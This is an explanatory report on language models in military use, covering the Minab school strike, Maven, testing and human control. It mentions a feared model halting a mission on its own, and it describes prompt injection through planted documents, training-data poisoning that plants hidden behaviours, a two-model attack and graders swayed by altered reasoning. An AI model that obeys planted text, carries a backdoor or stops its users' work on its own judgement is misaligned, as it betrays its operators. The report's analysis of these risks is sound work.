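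In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose moving the most important limits into state-owned software to stop companies from constraining states. This software would choose a model for each task, check the output against the state's rules, require human approval before any consequential action and log every step. The design is conceptual, and Wei and Shu withhold its proprietary details, so outsiders cannot test it. A ministry could loosen the software's rules as easily as tighten them, so the software would protect civilians only as well as those rules do.

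### Government versions that refuse less

Refusals designed for the public get in the way of military work. A commercial model may decline to tell a planner how far a bomb's fragments travel or to summarize a document marked Secret for an analyst, even when both have good reason to ask. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that it advertised as refusing less when working with classified material. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to remove their safeguards for use in the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

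"Removing safeguards" can mean switching off a filter, rewriting the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or training the refusals out of a model. An operator can quickly reverse the first two. Training changes the model's parameters, and the model may then behave differently in other respects too. A version that refuses less will answer the question about bomb fragments, but it is not necessarily more accurate, and its answer may be wrong.

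### What the vendor can see or change

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical control over them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This claim served the company's interests because it was contesting its designation as a supply-chain risk, as Newsday reported. But the claim is consistent with how closed networks work, because a company's staff cannot read the questions or alter the answers if the model's parameters are on servers with no connection to the company. A company would have more access if its contract gave cleared employees a role on the network.

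Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that a model might work out what operators were doing during a mission and stop working, Defense One reported in February. He also suggested that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to give false answers on purpose (Fortune, 2026).

A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so it does not learn from a mission as it does from training. It can still refuse a request mid-mission if something in its input triggers a refusal learned in training. Even without a kill switch, a model could contain a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training, and that person would need no connection to the model afterwards. Anthropic points out that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it, but tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

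The company controls what it delivers next. Each new version may refuse different requests and make different errors, and the company can also stop supplying new versions. Wei and Shu count both among the ways a supplier can influence military decisions without commanding anyone.

### Why a replacement needs new tests

Replacing the model file is quick, but changing everything people have built around the old model takes longer. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models. Defense One's sources said operators also have to rearrange the data they feed into the model, review how they share data with intelligence agencies and check that the replacement behaves as expected. The sources expected replacing Claude to take between three months and more than a year. Michael was more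 optimistic in MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*, because the department was already bringing in other models.

Some designs make it easier to replace a model. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one supplier's conventions. They would also keep approval rules out of the supplier's prompts and filters, let the customer freeze a version or return to an earlier one, and include a fallback mode in case no approved model is available. The War Department has adopted the general aim, and in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* it promises an architecture that prevents dependence on a single vendor.

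Even a fully interchangeable model needs new tests, because two models can use the same interface and behave differently. Vincent reported Michael as saying that Maven's users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude, and that each model had different strengths. If the old model kept the word "unconfirmed" when it summarised sightings and the new one tended to drop it, commanders would receive unconfirmed sightings as facts, even though every connection worked and no error message appeared.

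Richard and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent built around it, and both from the deployed system, which includes the people who use it. A good test result for the model alone does not carry over to the agent or the deployed system. In an agent, the output of one step becomes the input of the next, so a small difference can grow from step to step. An agent with a memory can also change from week to week even if none of its parts are replaced, so old test results may no longer apply to it.

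Users also have to adjust to the new model. People who spent months with Claude learned which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

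## What is known about the use of these models in war?

Armed forces have confirmed little about what language models do in combat. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists quoting unnamed officials, and their reports often call a whole platform such as Maven "AI". Readers cannot tell whether a language model, an image-recognition model or an ordinary database performed a given task. The two best-known systems in Israel's war in Gaza are not language models.

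### Gaza

Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender rates people. The Israeli military has acknowledged Gospel, and in November 2023 it described the system on its website as a way to produce targets quickly.

Most public information about the Israeli military's Lavender software comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said the software used surveillance data to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that a check of a sample found it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to the officers, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name,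 mostly to check that the person was a man. The military denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. No independent investigator has examined the software.

Commercial models entered military use mainly through transcription and translation. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube also means "payment". Translation software once gave the wrong meaning, and the person checking it missed the error at first. The mistake could have put people who were talking about money on a target list. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was also training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. It is unclear whether that model ever entered service.

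Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Unnamed sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare airstrikes. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its review supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft continued the rest of its business with the ministry.

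Microsoft reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. It could therefore confirm that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but not what the AI did with the calls or whether any strike depended on it.

### The raid in Caracas

On 3 January 2026 US special forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios' sources said the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not establish what it was used for. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used.

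In *Garbage In, Genocide Out*, a fiercely partisan commentary, Maavak claims that Claude had a "central role" in planning and carrying out the raid. That goes well beyond the reporting, which is as consistent with an analyst asking Claude to shorten a briefing as with Claude tracking Maduro's guards through intercepted calls.

### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US officials have been relatively open about Maven's part in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, spoke of a "variety of advanced AI tools", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cooper also said that people made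 the final decisions on what to strike and when.

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Maven did not necessarily find all of them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day. At least some of the sites had been in American databases for years, so part of Maven's work must have been sorting and matching known targets.

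Claude's use is nearly as well established, although the first accounts were anonymous. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported it at the start of the war. Pentagon officials have since spoken publicly of moving the work in Iran and on Maven to other models, which implies that Claude had been in use.

Claude's tasks are less certain. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. That seems to go beyond the chatbot Lauren Kahn described, but the two accounts may be compatible. An analyst could ask a chatbot with access to a target database for the ten most important naval sites and get a ranked list, which the analyst may or may not treat as a recommendation. Nobody has published a prompt, an answer or a count of the strikes in which Claude had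 any part.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in the southern town of Minab. His not knowing is plausible if, as Anthropic says, it cannot see how the military uses Claude. In that case, his statement that a human makes the final decision must rest on what the Pentagon has told him or on the terms of use.

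### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Local authorities counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to it.

Outsiders have established a good deal without access to secret files. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) uses satellite images to show a walled-off school with people in front of it in December 2025. The wall had gone up between 2013 and 2016. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find 'reasonable grounds' to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* summarises the mission's reasons,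 including that no other party to the war has Tomahawks. The mission also relied on press reports about a preliminary American inquiry, so its finding depends partly on the unnamed officials behind those reports.

The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, partly because survivors said missiles had struck it twice. If so, the missiles hit where their operators aimed them, and the operators were mistaken about what the building was. The mission called the strike a war crime. The White House and the State Department dismissed its report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

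The fullest account of the mistake, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* credits the same findings to Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

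According to these officials, the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, though commercial satellite images had shown a football pitch and play markings there since 2018. Staff entered that record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those it recommended for the first day. CNN's sources had earlier said the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated information.

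An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database. From the officials' description, it seems more likely that the people preparing the strike never saw the note than that someone read it and dismissed it, as the phrase "ignored warnings" in some reports suggests.

The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven. For reasons nobody has explained, these staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They had little time to check the intelligence themselves, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no one from that team reviewed the site. It is unknown whether a review would have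 caught the error.

Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often expect more of a tool than the contract specifies. Palantir's denial can therefore be correct even if misplaced trust in Maven contributed to the deaths. After the strike, the company built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven had lacked a check some staff had counted on, although it was feasible to build one.

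Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had curated the outdated data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, also saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a profession and that by 2017 he could hardly find recruits for it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

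A similar error happened without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence staff had misplaced a Yugoslav military agency on the map, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake were out of date. The old record is the only element common to every detailed account of Minab, and without it the school would probably not have been on the list. Haste, staff cuts and trust in Maven help explain why nobody caught it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

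None of the detailed accounts shows that a language model ranked the school, summarised its file or justified the strike, though Claude may have done some or all of these things.

The Pentagon's official inquiry, which began in March, could settle this. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Daily FT's *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for the findings to be made public. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. President Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By September the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, according to the officials who described it, but the Pentagon told Reuters that it "remains ongoing". The Pentagon had published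 nothing from the inquiry by 26 November.

### The Chinese ship

The role of a language model is much clearer in an incident from the spring of 2026, though there is less evidence for the incident itself. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, presents it as a more immediate danger than the rogue AI that worries the technology industry. The commentary takes its facts from a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

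Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises CNN's report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Officers discovered that AI had generated the report only when they looked more closely, shortly before a planned operation to intercept the ship.

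The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Readers are more likely to doubt a claim in a chatbot's answer than the same claim in the usual format of an intelligence report, which makes it look as if an analyst has already assessed it.

Four unnamed sources told CNN about the move to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source, who called the report "entirely false", said it "almost started a war". Biddle's headline presents that judgement as fact. Even if Americans had boarded the ship, China might only have protested.

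The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model invented the nuclear parts, misread an ambiguous term or repeated a mistake in the intercepts.

### The case for speed

Commanders value these tools because a modern force collects more images and intercepts than its staff can review. Cooper argued that AI lets leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. A force that destroys missile launchers before they fire also protects its own soldiers and cities.

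The evidence that these models speed up military work is fairly good. The best of it comes from officials of the Minab inquiry, who said Maven reduced hours of work to minutes and had no obvious reason to advertise it. Other figures deserve more caution. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian article about the war, reports that the technology let about 20 people do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. Those staff numbers match those from the American exercises of 2023 and 2024, so they were probably not measured in Iran.

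Faster work can also create demand for more targets. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London think tank RUSI, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders faced "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". By July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

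Software might also reduce mistakes. It does not get tired and can compare a target with thousands of records, including ones a hurried analyst would never open. If it had been connected to the right system, it might have found the 2019 note about the school. An Israeli officer told the Associated Press that AI had made intelligence more accurate and had often helped limit civilian casualties. The person who described Palantir's new check said it has already caught some anomalies.

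These statements come from people with an interest in the tools, and none includes an error rate. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects in images at roughly 60%, but that figure does not show how often strikes hit the wrong place. A useful comparison would measure both the share and the total number of strikes that were mistaken, with and without the software, in similar conditions. Both are needed because a tool that halves the share of mistaken strikes but triples the number of strikes causes 50% more mistakes.

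### Tracing an error to its source

To attribute an error, investigators have to reconstruct what each part of the system received and produced. For Minab, they would need the target's file as it stood on 28 February, with a date for every entry and image. They would also need Maven's logs to establish what put the site among the first day's targets, whether anyone asked a language model about it, and who opened the file and for how long. Training materials might show why staff thought Maven would detect outdated data.

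| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The record was wrong before any model used it | Unnamed officials say so, but the record is secret | Unknown, because the intelligence on the manifest is secret |
| Language model | The input was correct and the output false | No public evidence that a model handled the file | Unnamed sources blame a chatbot, which nobody has identified |
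| Person | Someone had the time, the information and the duty to check, and did not | Officials describe haste and misplaced trust in Maven | The analyst passed the answer on, but the checks required are unknown |

More than one row can apply to the same strike. Investigators can partly separate them by correcting one part and rerunning the rest. If Maven drops the Minab site once its record is corrected to "school", the bad record was decisive. If the chatbot is given an accurate manifest and still finds nuclear parts on the ship, the error comes from the model. They would have to repeat each test many times, because a language model's answers vary.

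Investigators would also need the exact version of the model, with its instructions and the documents it retrieved. For Iran, that is the version of Claude that ran in February. The Pentagon says it has since removed Anthropic's products from the networks where that version ran. If anyone kept the logs, the Pentagon has them. It could let independent investigators with security clearances examine them and publish the conclusions without the secret data.

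## How reliable are the models, and how are they tested?

A language model's error rate depends heavily on the task, so no single rate describes its military use. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test of staff work. It tested twenty models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Another AI model graded the answers against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts.

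The best model got 62% of the items right. Across all models, answers met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. The models were good at repeating the limits a commander had set but poor at working out what the commander would need to know next. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to notice because every sentence in the brief may be true. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as harmful, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as a confirmed fact.

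No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the result does not show that officers would do better. Four planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately with one another. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI. Meta, which makes the top-scoring model, bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. However, a grading model from a second supplier ranked the models in almost the same order.

Models do better when they only have to know the rules. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military law and doctrine, twenty mostly older models averaged between 81% and 95%. They refused at most 1.7% of the questions, but these tended to concentrate on serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. In the planning test, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without explanation, in every brief it wrote about one of the ten crises.

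### How answers go wrong

A model that lacks a fact may invent one. The War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites HalluLens, a civilian test in which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. They also made up details about things that do not exist, in the worst case 94% of the time. HalluLens dates from 2025 and makes models answer from memory, so a newer model with access to documents should do better. But an analyst who mistypes a regiment's number may still get a confident description of a regiment that does not exist.

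Answers can also change when nothing important in the question has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on civilian tasks in general research and airline customer service. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and broke some of the tools. The agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents also often failed at a task they had completed in an identical run.

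Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by giving each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because users can learn not to give it that task. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. The newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the research tasks, their confidence in individual answers was not a noticeably better guide to which ones were wrong.

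*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording science questions also cut the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Both had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have, so the drop may be larger or smaller in those models.

Improving a model will not remove errors caused by bad source data, such as the outdated record that officials blame for the strike on the Minab school. Source data can also introduce bias. Armed forces have the most reports on places they already watch, so if a model ranks districts by the number of suspicious reports, analysts who follow it may keep returning to the same ones.

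Performance also drops in conditions that were rare in the training data. The best-known military figures are for Maven's image recognition, not its language models. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven's accuracy was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The Pentagon has not published newer figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software has caught up with human analysts. A language model might have similar trouble with a rare dialect or with code words that soldiers invented after its training ended.

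### Planted text and corrupted training data

A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an order from its user. An enemy who expects an agent to read a certain website or captured file can plant text there to mislead it. Richard and colleagues point out that checking a document's format does not solve this, because the harmful part may be an ordinary sentence.

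Corrupted training data could plant the kind of hidden behaviour that Emil Michael feared from a rogue developer. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a harmless hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. They needed only a small number of corrupted documents, and that number barely grew with the size of the model. Their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

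Combining models adds another weakness. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Rabanser and colleagues did not include deliberate attacks in their tests, so an enemy could make the same agents perform worse than they did in those tests.

### How errors add up over ten steps

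Even when an agent rarely makes a mistake on any one step, errors can add up over a task with many steps. Suppose an agent prepares a summary of a possible target in ten steps, which include querying databases, converting coordinates and checking the no-strike list. If each step is right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Nearly one summary in five would contain an error.

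If a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the agent then redoes those steps correctly, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%.

| Share of errors the checks catch | Ten steps all right | Fifty steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 96% | 82% |

With good checks, a fifty-step task is about as reliable as a ten-step task without any.

Real errors are rarely independent. If most of them occur in a few difficult cases, more than 82% of the summaries will be free of errors, but the bad ones will tend to contain several. A check can also share the weakness of the step it follows. A second model that uses the same outdated database will approve the wrong label for the school. Simple software can verify that coordinates are complete and lie in the right country, but not that they belong to the right building. A person might notice the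 wrong building, though people also miss many errors in a machine's output.

Where a check is placed also matters. Richard and colleagues warn that an error gains authority each time one agent passes it to another, because the next agent treats it as established fact. They discuss separate checking agents at these handovers, along with records that let someone trace and reverse a step. A missile launch cannot be reversed, however, so the strictest check belongs before any irreversible action.

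### Testing a radar and testing a model

Military testers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it does what its users need. A rifle that meets every technical requirement on a clean range can still jam in mud, so in operational testing ordinary troops use the equipment in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The watchdog group POGO says in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOTandE Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that these tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat.

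A fixed requirement, such as detecting a fighter-sized aircraft at 150 kilometres in 95% of attempts, suits a radar well. Testers know that distance, altitude, weather and jamming matter, and they can fly aircraft at the extremes of each. If the radar works at those extremes, it will probably work in between. Its antenna will be the same next year, so the results stay useful.

A requirement that a model "answer intelligence questions correctly" has no such extremes to test. Nobody can list all the questions, and experts may disagree about the answers. Testers can try a thousand questions but have no good way of knowing which other questions those represent.

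Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that proposes moving units. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both reassign one unit, so a tester who sorts proposals by type and samples one of each may check the first and never see the second.

Commercial models also change every few months, and Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves little time to test each new one. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes one response. In March the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a system that would test new models continuously on military tasks, including with damaged networks and hostile inputs. The unit also wanted to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together,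 which would show whether a model helps its users.

### The August 2026 study of agents in command

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support the promises that armed forces make about AI agents in command and control. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They looked for what each practice assumes about the system being tested and found eight assumptions, in four groups. They argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents.

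| What testers assume | A radar | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe its behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | Detects objects within a stated range | Chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after approval |
| It stays the same, and so does its goal | Changes when engineers modify it | Builds up a memory, varies between runs and may reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Has fixed connections between its parts | May pass free text to other agents, whose separate plans can conflict |
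| An operator can supervise it | Has a display that an operator can learn | May act faster than an operator can follow |

Testers may collect accurate results that reveal little about the system in use. In one of the study's examples, an agent tracks ships at sea. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on its own guesses along with the actual sightings and does not mark which are which. The original test did not cover these guesses because they accumulate during the mission. No rule requires a new test, because no one has changed the software.

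Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently justify a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support. The first is that an agent can be trusted with one defined job in one defined setting. For other claims, testers would have to judge the whole sequence of steps, since an agent can reach an acceptable answer by an unsafe route. They would also need software to block forbidden actions before the agent carries them out, and would repeat the same task many times to measure how much the results normally vary.

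Some testing would continue after the agent entered service. For example, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved version, run it on a sample of real inputs and compare its behavior with that of the agent in use. Approval would expire under conditions set in advance, and someone would be responsible for whatever uncertainty remained.

These proposals are sensible but largely untested. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments on agents and could not see classified practice, which may be better. They took the idea of a defined setting partly from driverless cars, and acknowledge it will be harder to apply in war. Engineers can describe roads and weather in advance, but an enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits. Using AI models as graders would save labour, but the study cites research in which graders became much more likely to pass bad work when someone altered only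 the agent's written reasoning and not its actions.

### Fewer people to do the testing

The Pentagon's independent authority on weapons testing is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun failed tests, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

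In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to 30 civilian posts. Lawmakers put the earlier number at 126, but the table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, adds up to 89. By January 2026 the office had 45 staff. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes part of that drop to finished tests, cancellations and mergers. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track purchasing route, and staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid required tests.

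The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. Hegseth's order also stopped a support contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff said weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. GAO did not report a case of this happening. The lawmakers add that by the end of July 2026 all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

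The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, even as a Senate bill would give it new AI-testing duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Even at full strength, DOT&E would not have solved the problem, because it had developed its methods for equipment that changes slowly. A separate Responsible AI Division is responsible for assessing, testing and monitoring AI. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the division had filled three of its ten posts that month. The department relies on tests supplied by the companies that sell the models, according to War on the Rocks. These tests can be sound, but the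 companies choose which tasks to include.

### Fielding first and fixing later

Hegseth has defended faster fielding in general terms. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. Soldiers who wait years for a thoroughly tested tool have to fight without it until it arrives.

Wide use can also reveal a language model's rare errors faster than testing. If a model makes a particular error once in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Maven's 100,000 users could produce that many in an hour, with questions no tester would have thought of. GAO has also criticised the Pentagon for not involving testers early enough, and favours quick, repeated rounds of testing in which they take part.

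But users can report only the errors they notice. A clerk sees at once that a memo names the wrong unit, but an officer may never learn that a planning brief left out a risk. Omissions were the most common failure in the planning test. After a strike on a building, it can take months to establish what the building was. Good reviews from thousands of users are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic.

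Some faults appear only when an enemy jams the network or plants false text, so people using the models to draft award nominations will not find them. Discovering faults through use can be dangerous, as it was for the soldiers who found out under fire that their M16 rifles jammed. Realistic tests exposed the problems with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 before any crew had to rely on it in battle.

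Fast fielding therefore makes sense for paperwork, where users see most errors and can correct them easily. It is much harder to defend for choosing targets, unless someone tests the system under attack beforehand and follows up on its errors afterwards. That follow-up is not guaranteed. GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

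## Does human approval keep a person in control?

Military officials who defend AI in targeting usually say that a person makes the final decision. That statement is true whether the person spent an hour with the evidence or glanced at a yellow box on a screen.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a person "in the loop" if it stops and waits for approval before it acts. It has a person "on the loop" if it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. The operator of the Patriot air-defence system is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in auto-fire mode.

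Human supervision works only if the person can notice a mistake and react in time. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame the accidents on an established practice of relying on the system's automatic settings. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about pilots who direct drones, cites existing weapons that work so fast that their controllers feel overwhelmed.

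Waiting for approval avoids that problem, but AI agents may request permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, and the worse the operator copes when the machine fails.

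Under American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander might exercise that judgement beforehand, by choosing where a weapon may search and for how long.

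### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". It requires a person to understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it, not just formally approve it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the people, software and weapons as a whole.

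Tracking means that this combination responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher, but not if children are nearby, and a school bus stops beside it. If the drone crew spots the bus and calls off the strike, the system tracks the commander's reasons. A weapon that only matches the launcher's outline will strike whether or not the bus is there. Good test results do not prove tracking. For example, researchers built an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and it did well as long as the wolves stood in snow.

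Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. Suppose programmers know that their software never checks the age of a record, but they leave responsibility for strikes to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but believe the software does check. Nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for the strikes, so the system fails the condition even if a commander approves every strike. In the officials' account of Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which is close to this example.

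On this view, a commander can control a weapon without approving each shot, for example by using a well-tested one only in an empty stretch of sea. Some critics of autonomous weapons, however, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful strike can meet both conditions, so meeting them does not make an attack right. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so two honest inspectors could disagree about the same system.

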